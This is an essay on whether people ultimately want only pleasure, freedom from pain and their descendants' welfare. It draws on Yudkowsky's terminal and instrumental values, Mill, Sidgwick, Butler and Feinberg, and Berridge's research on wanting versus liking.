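# Pleasure, pain and descendants as candidate human terminal values

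## What it means to want something for its own sake

Hedonism is a family of philosophical views that give pleasure and pain a special place in human life. It has had defenders since the Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–271 BCE). One of these views, psychological hedonism, is the claim that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the absence of their own pain. Some people think this is nearly right but overstates how selfish people are, since parents plainly care how their children and grandchildren fare. They hold that people ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain for themselves and their descendants. We will call this view the extended hedonic proposal.

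According to the proposal, people ultimately want only what is on the short list. They want other things, such as wages and dental appointments, for the sake of something on the list, and they want what is on the list for no further reason. Whether this is true depends on what it means to want something for its own sake, which is harder to define than it looks.

### Terminal and instrumental values

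Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) begins with a woman who wants chocolate from the supermarket. To drive there she must get into her car, which requires her keys, so she puts them in her pocket. Then she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, and she takes the keys out again. The keys, the car and the road are unchanged, but she wanted them only to get the chocolate.

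The keys and the drive had instrumental value for her: she wanted them only because she believed they would lead to something else she wanted. A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and not only for what it leads to. Philosophers also speak of an ultimate desire, an intrinsic desire or a final end. (The chocolate may not be the end of the chain either. A hedonist will say that she wanted it for the pleasure of eating it.)

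English uses "want" both for things we want for their own sake and for things we want as a means to something else, which makes the difference easy to miss. In Yudkowsky's second example, a man wants to save his sister's life and wants to give her penicillin. He wants to give her the penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia, and if he expected it to kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her. His wish to save her life does not depend on what he expects saving her to lead to.

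One way to look for terminal values is to keep asking why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) does this for goodness. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. We can then ask what is good about pleasure. At some point the only answer left is that the thing just is good, and that thing is good in its own right. We can ask why a person wants something in the same way, though if she runs out of answers, she may have reached something she wants for its own sake or may simply not know her own reasons.

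Yudkowsky himself raises a difficulty with the definition. The man would weep and withhold the penicillin if saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, so his wish to save her does depend on its consequences. Almost any end would fail the definition in this way, since one can invent consequences bad enough to make a person give it up.

Yudkowsky's answer is to leave English behind and describe a very simple decision-maker. It has a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a set of probabilities for each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action is

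EU(action) = the sum, over all outcomes, of U(outcome) × P(outcome given action)

and the decision-maker picks the action with the highest total. Let the sister's survival have utility 1 and her death 0. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, without it 0.3. The expected utilities are then 0.9 and 0.3, and the brother gives the penicillin.

The outcomes in this model are whole futures. "She recovers, and then a black hole swallows the Earth" is one outcome with one score. Suppose her recovery adds 1 to the score of any future and the loss of the Earth subtracts 1,000. The brother will now withhold the drug, but her recovery still adds 1. If the Earth were doomed either way, he would choose the future in which she gets well first. On this account, a terminal value is a term in the utility function over whole outcomes, and other terms can outweigh it.

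People can sacrifice something they want for its own sake, whatever it is, when something else matters more to them. A martyr who accepts torture may still have freedom from pain as one of her ends, and a scholar who abandons his research to support his family may still have wanted knowledge for its own sake.

The bare model, in which actions lead straight to outcomes, has no instrumental values. They appear once the model includes the steps in between. If a state regularly leads to an outcome the planner wants, the planner can save effort by aiming at that state, but this does not help in cases where the state would not lead to the outcome. For example, someone who wants to get into her car so that she can drive it does not rip the door off with a steam shovel. Instrumental values also depend on factual beliefs. If the brother came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would stop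 wanting to give it to his sister, even though what he wants for her would not have changed.

The model is an idealisation, and according to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value*, it is unknown whether real people have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. The model still helps clarify what an end is. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who claims that a mother helps her son only to have the happy belief that he is doing well. Someone objects that a mother may push her son out of the path of a truck and die doing it. The philosopher answers that she must have attached more importance to that decision than to any other. Yudkowsky thinks this answer changes the subject from which futures the mother ranks highest to which action she ranked highest. Any decision-maker ranks its chosen action highest, whatever future it is aiming at, so that ranking alone doesn't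 support the philosopher's claim. The claim could still be true of many mothers, but he has to defend it as a claim about futures.

These terms have another sense in psychology. In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), the social psychologist Milton Rokeach used "terminal values" for desirable end-states of existence, such as a comfortable life, family security, wisdom or pleasure, and "instrumental values" for desirable ways of behaving, such as being honest or ambitious. He asked people to rank eighteen of each. Rokeach sorted values by whether they concern a condition of life or a manner of conduct, not by why a person holds them. Someone may therefore want family security, one of his terminal values, only for the peace of mind it brings, and can want to be honest, one of his instrumental values, for its own sake.

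### Mixed motives and parts of an end

People want some things both for their own sake and as a means to something else. The University of Notre Dame's *Why Be Good?* introduces the subject with a passage from Plato's *Republic* in which Glaucon sorts goods into three kinds. People welcome some, such as harmless pleasures, only for themselves. They put up with others, such as physical training and medical treatment, only for the rewards. They welcome health, sight and knowledge for both reasons.

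The most important case for the extended proposal is a parent's desire for a child's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep if the child did badly. The entry defines wanting something intrinsically as wanting it at least partly for its own sake. Evidence that parents benefit from their children's welfare, through sleep, pride or support in old age, therefore cannot by itself show that they want it only as a means. One would have to show that the desire disappears when the benefit does.

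Things wanted as parts of an end are harder to classify. The best-known discussion is in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill held that people desire nothing as an end except happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. He also admitted that people desire virtue and money for their own sake. He reconciled these claims by saying that virtue and money can be parts of happiness. Similarly, music is part of a music lover's happiness rather than a means to it. People at first want money only for what it will buy, but through long association they come to want it directly, and often want to possess it more than they want to spend it. Mill thought that money had then become part of their happiness.

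In the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) called Mill's claim that money can become part of happiness contemptible nonsense. He argued that if happiness is a feeling, coins cannot be part of it, because coins are not in anybody's mind. He thought Mill had relabelled a mere means as part of the end, and so had erased the distinction between means and ends on which his hedonism rested.

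The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *happiness desire and will* offers a more charitable reading. When generous people look ahead to making a gift, they are pleased by the thought of the gift itself, not by the thought of how much they will enjoy giving it. Their desire to give does not come from a desire to feel good, and in that sense giving is part of their happiness rather than a means to it. This description is believable, but it may not help a hedonist, because it implies that what these people want is to give.

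The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a further distinction that clears up part of the quarrel. Suppose a man woken by a drunken reveller wants to stop himself yelling out of the window, because he wants to be civil. Keeping quiet is an instance of civility, not a cause of it, and philosophers call his wish to keep quiet a "realizer" desire. Enjoying a piece of music is likewise an instance of pleasure, so a hedonist can accept that people want that enjoyment with nothing further in view. Coins are not instances of pleasure, and neither is another person's having received a gift. If the miser wants the coins for themselves, he has an end that is not on Mill's list. If he wants the pleasure of owning them, the coins are only a means, and Mill's list survives. I think Moore was right about the coins but judged the music example too quickly.

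### What moves people and what is worth having

Psychological hedonism is a claim about what motivates people, while hedonism about value holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, whatever people in fact want. Either could be true without the other, but they are easy to confuse, partly because some famous hedonists, including Jeremy Bentham, asserted both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* notes.

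Psychological hedonism would be true of a population whose members ultimately wanted only their own pleasure, even if some of them got it by watching others suffer. Many people would still deny that these cruel pleasures are good in themselves, and if they are right, hedonism about value is false. Chris Heathwood's *Hedonism* (2013) sets out the hedonist reply that the conduct is monstrous, but the pleasure, considered purely in itself, may still be good for the person who has it. Discoveries about people's motives would not settle this dispute, because it is about what is good rather than what people want.

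In the opposite case, a pianist wants to play her part just right for its own sake, so psychological hedonism is false of her. But playing well might still make her life better only through the enjoyment it gives her, as hedonists about value would say. They can even advise her not to aim at enjoyment, because some people enjoy their lives most when they aim at other things.

Mill tried to infer what is good from what people desire. He argued that just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it. Moore accused him of confusing what people desire with what is worth desiring. Heathwood adds that the argument needs a second premise, that only what a person desires for its own sake is good for that person. But this premise is a rival theory, on which desire rather than pleasure is the basic source of a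 good life, so a hedonist who relies on it has given up hedonism.

The extended hedonic proposal is a claim about people's motives, so a proof that knowledge has worth apart from any pleasure would not refute it unless people also want knowledge for its own sake.

### How broadly to take "pleasure" and "pain"

Philosophers use "pleasure" and "pain" much more broadly than people do in ordinary speech, where a hedonist is someone devoted to food, drink and sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts relief, gratitude, tranquility and Schadenfreude as pleasures, and boredom, guilt, grief and unease as pains. Heathwood's examples of pleasures include helping a friend and solving a problem. Psychologists call the pleasant or unpleasant side of a mental state its valence, so toothache and remorse both have negative valence even though they otherwise have little in common.

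If "pleasure" and "pain" are used broadly enough to include pride and guilt, a hedonist can explain why people climb cold mountains or sit up with sick friends. The climber may want to feel proud, and the person sitting up may want to avoid the guilt of staying away. These explanations may be false, but because they are available, these examples alone don't refute hedonism.

Philosophers disagree about what all these pleasures share. According to what Heathwood calls the felt-quality theory, pleasure is one distinctive feeling that many activities cause. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for such a feeling in his own experience and could not find it. Another problem is that a creature that had the supposed feeling but was not at all drawn to it would hardly seem to be enjoying itself. Attitudinal theorists say instead that an experience is pleasant because the person likes it,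 or wants it while having it.

The definition of pleasure affects how strong the proposal is. If a pleasant experience is by definition one that a person wants while having it, it is unsurprising that people want pleasant experiences. The claim that they want *only* such experiences, their own or their descendants', is still bold. Even the broadest sense of "pleasure" covers only states of mind, so it excludes a son's survival, which his mother might want for its own sake.

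### Two ways for a list to fail

A proposed list of terminal values can mistakenly include something people want only as a means to something else. In Yudkowsky's example, a man wants to ban guns in order to reduce crime. It may take him a moment to notice that reducing crime is also a means, to human lives and human happiness. In the extended proposal, the welfare of descendants may be such a mistake. If parents want it only because their own peace of mind depends on it, it is not a terminal value, and the proposal reduces to psychological hedonism.

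The list can also leave something out. It is complete only if a person is indifferent between any two outcomes that match on every item. Heathwood regards desires about what happens after one's death as especially awkward for psychological hedonists, and they are awkward for this list too. Suppose a childless novelist wants people to read her books after she dies. She will feel nothing then, and she has no descendants who could. If she wants this for its own sake, and not because the thought of it comforts her now, the list is incomplete.

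In the decision model, the extended proposal makes a person's utility depend on four quantities: her own pleasure and pain, and her descendants' pleasure and pain. A quantity is merely instrumental if changing it while holding the others fixed never changes her utility. The list is incomplete if her utility can change while all four stay the same.

Correcting these faults requires opposite changes to the list. A strict psychological hedonist would remove descendants, while a pluralist about motives would add something. The pluralist holds that people have several terminal values and that at least one of them is neither pleasure nor the avoidance of pain. Both complaints could be correct about the same person. A man might care about his grandchildren's happiness only for the sake of his own comfort, and want to know how the universe began just for the sake of knowing.

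## The claim that only pleasure and pain move us

The most famous statement of psychological hedonism comes from Bentham, who wrote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that nature has put mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". He thought that they determine what people will do as well as what they ought to do, and that trying to escape their rule would only confirm it.

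Mill made much the same claim in *Utilitarianism*, but treated it as a question of fact that people could settle by observing themselves and others. He said that desiring a thing and finding the thought of it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact, and that it is "a physical and metaphysical impossibility" to desire anything except in proportion to how pleasant the idea of it is.

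Descendants do not belong on the extended proposal's list if Bentham and Mill were right that only pleasure and pain move us. But if they were wrong because people also want knowledge or revenge for its own sake, the list is incomplete even with descendants on it.

### Versions of the claim

Few people doubt that pleasure and pain often move us, but psychological hedonists hold that nothing else ever does. A weaker view is that pleasure and pain are our predominant motives, with exceptions when little of either is at stake or when a great deal else is. This is easier to believe, but each exception involves some other motive, so the weaker view cannot support the claim that only pleasure and pain move us.

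The claim has to be about the pleasure people expect, not the pleasure they get. Someone who steps under a scalding shower, thinking it is warm, did not want to be scalded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such cases among the objections that hedonists can answer quickly.

Hedonists disagree about whether people seek particular pleasures or the best overall balance of pleasure over pain. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, quotes Bentham's strict version: on every occasion, each person does whatever he thinks at that moment will contribute most to his own greatest happiness. In the decision model, such a person's utility is his total future pleasure minus his total future pain, and he always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Mill thought instead that people often choose a nearer good that they know is smaller, as when they ruin their health through indulgence.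 Sidgwick believed that the psychological hedonists of his day would side with Mill. Mill's version is truer to life than Bentham's but harder to test, because a hedonist who accepts it can explain a man's choice whether he takes a third drink or refuses it.

Mill narrowed the claim further. He admitted that a person of settled virtue carries out his purposes without thinking of the pleasure in them, even when they bring him more pain than pleasure. Mill thought that desire first produces the will to do something, but that after enough repetition the will can become a habit that no longer needs the desire. People may then desire a thing only because they have long willed it. His hedonism is therefore a theory of what people desire, not of everything they do on purpose.

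Versions of the claim also differ in whose pleasure they cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a narrow version, that people want only their own pleasure, from a wider one, that they want only their own pleasure and that of people close to them. Philosophers usually take Bentham and Mill to have held the narrow version. The extended proposal resembles the wider one, with descendants in place of people close to them.

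### Why people believe it

One argument comes from asking people why they want things. A woman is saving money because she wants a holiday, and she wants the holiday because she enjoys swimming in the sea. To ask why she wants to enjoy herself seems silly. The argument has three premises:

1. A chain of reasons for wanting something stops somewhere.
2. It always stops at a pleasant feeling, or at relief from an unpleasant one.
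3. A person wants for its own sake whatever the chain stops at.

The weak premise is that the chain always stops at a feeling. A father who pays for his daughter's violin lessons may say he wants her to have a good life. If asked why, he might answer that he would be miserable otherwise, but he might just as well find the question as silly as the one about enjoyment.

Hedonists can support the premise by pointing out that people usually feel pleasure when they get what they want. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, doubts that this happens so regularly, since people often get what they wanted and feel nothing, or feel let down. Even if pleasure always followed, that would not show that people were seeking it. Feinberg borrows William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal throughout its Atlantic crossing even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

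A more cynical hedonist will say that the father is deceiving himself. People often give noble reasons for things they did to win praise or enjoy a good conscience, so perhaps they always do. Feinberg finds no logical mistake in this argument, but he thinks it lacks evidence, because the fact that self-deception is common doesn't show that it is universal. Sidgwick considered the related idea that pleasure is the unconscious aim of everything we do. He thought it about as hard to prove as to disprove, because if we ignore what people are aware of wanting, we have no clear way to tell which of an action's many results was its aim. He also thought that if we did look for aims in the body's unconscious workings, the preservation of the organism or its kind would be a better candidate than pleasure.

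A second argument is that hedonism is simpler than its rivals. Pleasure sometimes moves us, a hedonist can describe every other case in the same terms, and a theory with one motive is more unified than a theory with many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that unity is only one virtue in a theory. A theory of motivation also has to fit the cases, and a hedonist who can describe each case in terms of pleasure has not yet shown that any of the descriptions is true. One could also construct rival theories that are just as unified. We sometimes act to survive, to improve ourselves, or to look after those close to us, and with some ingenuity one could describe everything we do as serving any one of these aims.

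Some hedonists argue instead from egoism. They argue that everyone always pursues what they take to be their own good, and that everyone takes their own good to be pleasure, so everyone always pursues pleasure. But many people believe that having friends or knowledge makes their lives better, whether or not it pleases them. To defend the argument, a hedonist has to say that these people are wrong about their own beliefs.

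The argument from learning is more interesting because it starts from a partly true premise. Parents and teachers use rewards and punishments to make children honest and polite. Mill explains how people come to love virtue and money in a similar way. A hedonist may conclude that pleasure was what these people wanted all along.

The conclusion needs a further premise, that a desire which began as a means to pleasure always remains one. Mill's own example of the miser, who would rather own money than spend it, is evidence against that premise. Sidgwick also doubted that our desires start out aimed at pleasure. As far as he could observe, young children act more on direct impulse than adults do and aim less at pleasure. But he thought that even if all our earliest appetites had been for pleasure, this would be little evidence of what adults want now.

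Feinberg points out that a child who has learned only that lying brings punishment has a reason to lie whenever nobody will find out. Parents who punish lying hope that the child will eventually tell the truth because it is right. If they ever succeed, reward and punishment have produced a desire for something other than reward.

### A recent statement, and the mother who dies for her son

*Rock bottom terminal value*, a recent post on the forum LessWrong, tries to reduce all human values to one. The writer begins with life and consciousness, which come first on a well-known list of terminal values by the philosopher William Frankena. The writer wants both only in order to be happy, and would not want them if existence were nothing but pain and misery. According to the post, all other values "bottom out" in happiness or flourishing in the same way.

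The example of life does not show this. Someone may want life for its own sake and still refuse a life of unbroken pain, because the pain may outweigh it. A better test would be a life with neither pleasure nor pain, such as a long stretch of calm, neutral awareness. If the writer would be indifferent between that and nothing at all, life is only a means for the writer, though others might choose differently.

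The post then considers a mother who sacrifices herself for her son. She expects to be dead, so she cannot be doing it for happiness she will feel. The writer accepts this and says that she values the result itself, a world in which her son lives and she does not, rather than the act or her experience of the result. She judges that world to be "more flourishing" than the alternative. The writer concludes that the terminal value common to everyone is the happiest, most flourishing outcome "as the agent judges it".

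These last words change the claim. In the discussion of life and consciousness, happiness was something a person feels. If it now meant the total happiness in the world, the mother would be an impartial benefactor. But many mothers would save their son even if that meant leaving two other children to drown, each with as much happiness ahead as he has. The world would then probably contain less happiness, yet the writer could still say that the mother had chosen the more flourishing outcome as she judged it, because happiness now means whatever outcome she ranks highest.

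The writer applies the same formula to sociopaths, who also seek the outcome they consider best but prefer outcomes that most people find abominable. By this formula, a man who wants strangers to suffer and a woman who wants them to thrive have the same terminal value. But they share only a preference for some futures over others, which every decision-maker with a utility function has, whatever the function contains. The writer avoids the mistake of Yudkowsky's philosopher, who ranked the mother's actions instead of the futures she was choosing between, but still calls the top-ranked future happy no matter what is in it.

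In the comments, another user suggests that happiness is made up of separate goods, and lists some that evolution has given us, including enough sleep, trees and flowers nearby, and the good opinion of one's tribe. The writer first replies that these are all instrumental, but later decides that the most basic value is "valuing" itself. Someone dying of thirst might give up many treasured things for water, but might not want the water if drinking it meant never valuing anything again. That may well be true, but people who all value valuing could still disagree about everything else, so we can't infer from it what any of them would choose.

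### When the claim is trivial and when it is doubtful

Mill's formula invites a similar confusion, which Sidgwick traces to an ambiguity in ordinary English. To say that a man does "as he pleases" means only that he chooses freely, whatever he hopes to feel. If "pleasant" likewise means only "attractive to the will", then it is true by definition that people desire what is pleasant. Sidgwick noticed that Mill could not consistently have meant this, because Mill told his readers to settle the matter by careful self-observation, and a claim that is true by definition needs no observation to confirm it.

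Feinberg's general rule is that a statement that is true by definition cannot establish a fact about the world. He applies it to a common argument for egoism, that because I always act on my own desires, I am always seeking something for myself. Every voluntary act comes from the agent's own motive, but it does not follow that the motive is selfish, because that depends on what the motive aims at, not on who has it. The word "satisfaction" causes the same confusion. In one sense, my desire is satisfied as soon as what I wanted happens, even if I never hear of it. In this sense, "everyone seeks satisfaction" means only that people want what they want to happen.

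A hedonist can use words this way, but it gains him nothing. In *Upon the Love of Our Neighbour*, a sermon from the 1720s, the Anglican bishop Joseph Butler allowed that one could call every action self-love, because a person's affections and the pleasure of gratifying them are his own. We would then need new words to distinguish a man who coolly works out what is to his advantage from a man who ruins himself to harm an enemy, and the same disagreement would start again in those words.

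The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Mill as saying that generous people want to give because the thought of giving pleases them. This claim isn't trivial, because it is about what produces a desire and could be false. But giving is still what these people want. The role of such feelings in producing choices is central to the philosopher Peter Carruthers's revised hedonism.

A hedonist who accepts the felt-quality theory of pleasure makes a substantive claim, that everyone is after one particular feeling, but the claim may be false. Feinberg takes the feeling to be a pleasant bodily sensation, such as the sweetness of sugar or the warmth of a bath. He says that when he is hungry he usually wants steak and potatoes, and that he eats for the taste only occasionally, in an expensive restaurant. If the hedonist were right, everyone would approach everything as a gourmet approaches food,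 for the pleasant sensations. Feinberg also finds it incredible that Christian martyrs went to the lions for such sensations.

Feinberg thinks that a hedonist who doesn't take "pleasure" to mean bodily sensations must take it to mean the satisfaction of getting what one wants, and that this leads to a regress. If people want only satisfaction, we can ask which desires they want satisfied. Those can only be desires for satisfaction, so we must ask again, without end. The regress refutes the view that every pleasure is the satisfaction of a desire and that every desire is for such pleasure. But a hedonist can instead say that pride, relief and amusement, though not bodily sensations, feel good in the same way as a warm bath does, whether or not anyone wanted them beforehand. That version has content and avoids the regress. Its defender still has to find the common quality, which Sidgwick could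 not find in his own experience, and show that people want nothing else.

### Hunger, curiosity and revenge

Butler thought he could show this to be impossible. He distinguished self-love, a person's general desire for his own happiness, from the many particular appetites and affections, which aim at external things. According to EBSCO's reference summary, *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel by Joseph Butler*, an external thing in this sense is anything that is not a state of the agent, such as eating food, kicking someone or building a house.

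Butler argued that eating food gives a hungry man more pleasure than swallowing a stone would because he already has an appetite for food and none for stones. So the appetite comes before the pleasure, and it is directed at the food. Butler also concluded that a man who had self-love and no other desires could not be happy, since happiness consists in gratifying particular desires.

Butler's other examples, in the preface to his sermons, include the desires for esteem and for knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hume added thirst, the passions for fame, power and vengeance, and the desire for another person's happiness. Revenge is a useful example because people who doubt that anyone is truly kind may still believe that a man will ruin himself to destroy an enemy. Butler thought benevolence was no more disinterested than ambition or hatred, because all three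 aim at something other than one's own happiness.

Feinberg applies Butler's reasoning to a possibly apocryphal story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was arguing in a coach that all good deeds are selfish when he saw a sow squealing because her piglets were drowning in a bog. He stopped the coach and pulled them out. His companion asked where the selfishness was, and Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg answers that if Lincoln had cared nothing for the pigs, leaving them would not have disturbed his peace of mind.

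But this does not follow. The scrape of a fork on a plate can spoil my peace of mind although I have no concern for the fork or the plate, and I stop it for relief. Squealing might have distressed Lincoln in the same way. Butler's argument about the stone has the same gap. Food pleases a man only if he is disposed to enjoy it, but being disposed to enjoy something is not the same as already wanting it. Sidgwick partly saw this. He thought Butler had "over-stated his case", because many pleasures of sight, hearing and smell come to us without any earlier desire for them. He said it was conceivable that our primary desires were all for pleasures of this kind.

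Sidgwick rejected psychological hedonism because of what he observed in himself. Hunger seemed to him a direct impulse to eat. He thought the desire for the pleasure of eating was separate, as in a glutton who sometimes works up an appetite to enjoy his dinner more, and sometimes holds back from eating to make the enjoyment last. He also denied that hunger is merely a wish to escape discomfort, since he found ordinary hunger not at all painful. When a strong desire does become painful, the wish to end the pain can lead a person to suppress the desire, whereas the desire itself leads him to pursue its object.

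Sidgwick made a similar observation about pity. The easiest way to escape the pain of seeing someone suffer is often to turn away and think of something else. He said that we sometimes notice an impulse to do this and can tell it apart from the impulse to help. This is evidence against the account on which Lincoln only wanted the noise to stop, since he could have let the coach drive on out of earshot, though he might have expected the memory to keep troubling him. The psychologist Daniel Batson later designed experiments around much the same choice between helping and escaping.

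### What the hedonist still has to prove

Hedonists can grant that people want food, knowledge and revenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their best reply, which distinguishes basic desires for terminal values from non-basic desires for instrumental ones. Hedonists can then say that all basic desires are for one's own pleasure, and that people want everything else only because they think it will or might bring them pleasure.

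This reply defeats Butler's examples only as evidence that people want things other than pleasure. It leaves open whether people want those things as means to pleasure. The hedonist can also connect a desire with pleasure in many ways. A person may expect to enjoy getting the thing, or may enjoy the wanting itself, as a fan might enjoy wishing to be a hobbit although he will never be one.

That last possibility shows how easily the reply can go wrong, because the hedonist needs the desire to depend on the thought of pleasure. If the fan just wants to be a hobbit and happens to enjoy wanting it, the pleasure is a side effect and the desire may still be basic. Finding some pleasure alongside every desire is therefore not enough. As with the father who loses sleep over his child, the hedonist has to show that the desire would disappear if the expected benefit did.

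Suppose a woman wants to know who murdered her brother, but becomes convinced that the answer will give her no relief and that a doctor could remove her distress at not knowing. If she then loses interest, the hedonist was right about her. If she declines the treatment and keeps searching, her curiosity does not seem to depend on any expected comfort, and the hedonist must say that she unknowingly expects some other pleasure. The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would supply all the feelings of a good life without the life itself, raises a similar question about everything a person wants.

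Hedonists can always explain an apparent desire for something else as a desire for pleasure or for avoiding pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that being able to give such an explanation is no reason to think it true. The hedonist's explanation has to be more plausible than the straightforward one in every case, because the claim is about all desires, and one person who wants one other thing for its own sake is enough to refute it. Critics would also find it hard to show that such a desire is basic. Introspection does not easily separate basic from non-basic desires, and even designing a study that could separate them would be hard.

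### The soldier and the dying woman

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples that challenge the reply. In one, a soldier chooses a painful death to save his comrades. Hedonists have suggested that he expects a joyful afterlife, or a half-second of pleasure in his own heroism. Neither explanation is likely to be true of every such soldier.

A better hedonist explanation is that the soldier could not bear the guilt of living on. How much guilt this takes depends on the version of hedonism. On Bentham's version, he compares the total pleasure and pain in each possible future. Suppose that, leaving guilt aside, he expects the pleasures of the rest of his life to come to 100 and its pains to 60. Death scores zero because it brings no further feelings, or slightly less if dying hurts. He will choose it only if he expects more than 40 units of guilt from surviving, so that the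 pain in his remaining life would outweigh the pleasure. Some soldiers may expect that much guilt. But many people who lose comrades recover and are glad to be alive, and a soldier could know that and still jump on the grenade.

Mill's version requires less, because he holds that a near feeling can outweigh a greater but more distant one. The horror of doing nothing for the next two seconds might be enough to move the soldier. Mill could also say that training had made the act a habit, so that the soldier willed it without desiring anything. These explanations fit a death chosen in an instant better than one a person has days to consider. Feinberg raises a similar difficulty when he observes that people have sacrificed themselves to kill enemies as often as to save friends.

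The other case is a dying woman who fights to stay alive, knowing full well that she has much pain and little or no pleasure left. On the net-balance version, she should want to die, because each further day lowers her total. A hedonist may reply that she secretly still hopes for some pleasure. A more plausible explanation is that she is terrified of death and clings to life to keep the terror off. But staying alive does not end the terror, and often prolongs it. If she wanted only to stop being afraid, she should welcome a drug that calmed her completely and shortened her life by a week. Some dying people would take it, but those who would rather be frightened and alive appear to want to live for its own sake.

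The extended hedonic proposal explains both cases only a little better than Bentham's does. The soldier's comrades are not his descendants, and he may have no children. The dying woman may be holding on to see a grandchild born, but this need not add to the grandchild's pleasure, and people without grandchildren hold on too.

Sidgwick thought we should expect such conflicts. If we constantly act on impulses towards things other than our own happiness, one of these impulses will sometimes lead us to give up more happiness than we gain. His everyday example is a man who has fasted too long and eats far more than he knows to be good for him. Even while eating, he does not think the pleasure of the extra food is worth the harm. He eats because his impulse to eat overrides his judgment. Sidgwick allowed that someone who gives up everything for truth or freedom may find enough delight in serving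 the cause to make up for what he loses. But he thought a person may also make the sacrifice without expecting that much delight.

### The paradox of hedonism

People who aim too directly at their own pleasure often get less of it. Sidgwick called this the "fundamental paradox of Hedonism". A hunter who keeps thinking about his own enjoyment never feels the full excitement of the hunt, and an artist gets the deepest pleasure from her work while she is thinking about the work. In Sidgwick's best example, an ordinary player has no desire to win before a game begins, and wants only the enjoyment of a close contest. To get that enjoyment he has to start wanting to win, and by the end, victory matters to him a good deal. Sidgwick did not think the paradox applied much to passive pleasures of the senses. A warm bath, for example, is pleasant even to someone who takes it for the pleasure.

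Feinberg thinks the paradox of hedonism refutes psychological hedonism. He imagines a man called Jones who wants nothing except his own happiness. Jones has no curiosity, doesn't enjoy novels, music, sport, sunshine or conversation, and cares about nobody. He is bound to be miserable. Feinberg concludes that happiness requires desires for things other than happiness, and that since some people are happy, some people must have such desires.

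The example is unfair to the hedonist because Feinberg has taken away Jones's pleasures along with his desires. A man who hears music as noise will not enjoy a concert, whatever his reasons for going. A fairer example would let Jones love the sound of a cello and the taste of plums, and seek them out only because he enjoys them. He might lack the pleasures of ambition and friendship, but he would have some happiness, so a person can be happy without wanting anything besides pleasure.

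More importantly, psychological hedonism is a claim about what people want, and people can want something and pursue it badly. An insomniac wants to sleep, but trying hard to fall asleep keeps him awake. Sidgwick concluded that the pursuit of pleasure is "practically self-limiting" rather than self-defeating, meaning that a sensible pleasure-seeker will put pleasure out of his mind for much of the time. He thought this was quite easy, since people who take up an occupation to relieve boredom soon become absorbed in it, and even someone who at first cared only about pleasure could usually acquire other interests by working at them.

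The hedonist still has to explain the interests that such a person acquires. If the player in the middle of the game wants to win for its own sake, then at that moment he has a terminal value other than pleasure, even though he took it on for the sake of pleasure. The hedonist will reply that he wants to win only for the enjoyment, and has stopped thinking about the enjoyment because thinking about it would spoil it. This is possible, since people often act for reasons they aren't thinking about. A commuter walking to the station may think only about the traffic, although she is walking there to get to work. The player's absorption in the game is therefore consistent with both accounts. It does rule out the view that people always have their own pleasure consciously in view, which Sidgwick was most concerned to deny.

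## Whether anticipated feeling drives choice

Some hedonists accept that people want things such as food and revenge, but claim that people want them only for the pleasure they expect from them. If so, a desire should fade when the expectation of pleasure does. Sidgwick and Feinberg had to judge this by introspection and imagined cases. Since the 1980s, neuroscientists have tested a closely related claim by changing how hard an animal pursues a reward and checking whether its enjoyment changes too.

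### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The psychologist Kent Berridge thought so too, until his own experiments changed his mind. He and his colleague Terry Robinson describe this in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, a review of their later work on addiction (Robinson and Berridge, 2024).

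Berridge measured a rat's pleasure by its facial reactions to taste. Rats, like human infants, apes and monkeys, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. An experimenter can put sugar water straight into a rat's mouth and count these reactions, so the count does not depend on how hard the rat is willing to work for the sugar.

Drugs that block dopamine did not change how much the rats licked their lips, though they should have reduced it if dopamine caused the pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues then used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, yet they reacted to sugar in the mouth just as normal rats do. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, so their reactions were not a fixed reflex. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue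 and eat more food, but they showed no sign of liking it more.

Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is needed for "wanting" rewards but not for "liking" them. They use "wanting" for the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on an animal, and "liking" for the enjoyment of the reward. They had already reviewed the case for separating the two in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998). In *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), they wrote that wanting depends on large and robust brain systems, while liking depends on smaller and more fragile ones.

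A rat's facial expressions are an indirect measure of pleasure, but studies of people, who can describe their feelings, give similar results. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward without reducing how much they say they like it. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, rate sugar and chocolate as highly as other people do, even when they have become apathetic about them.

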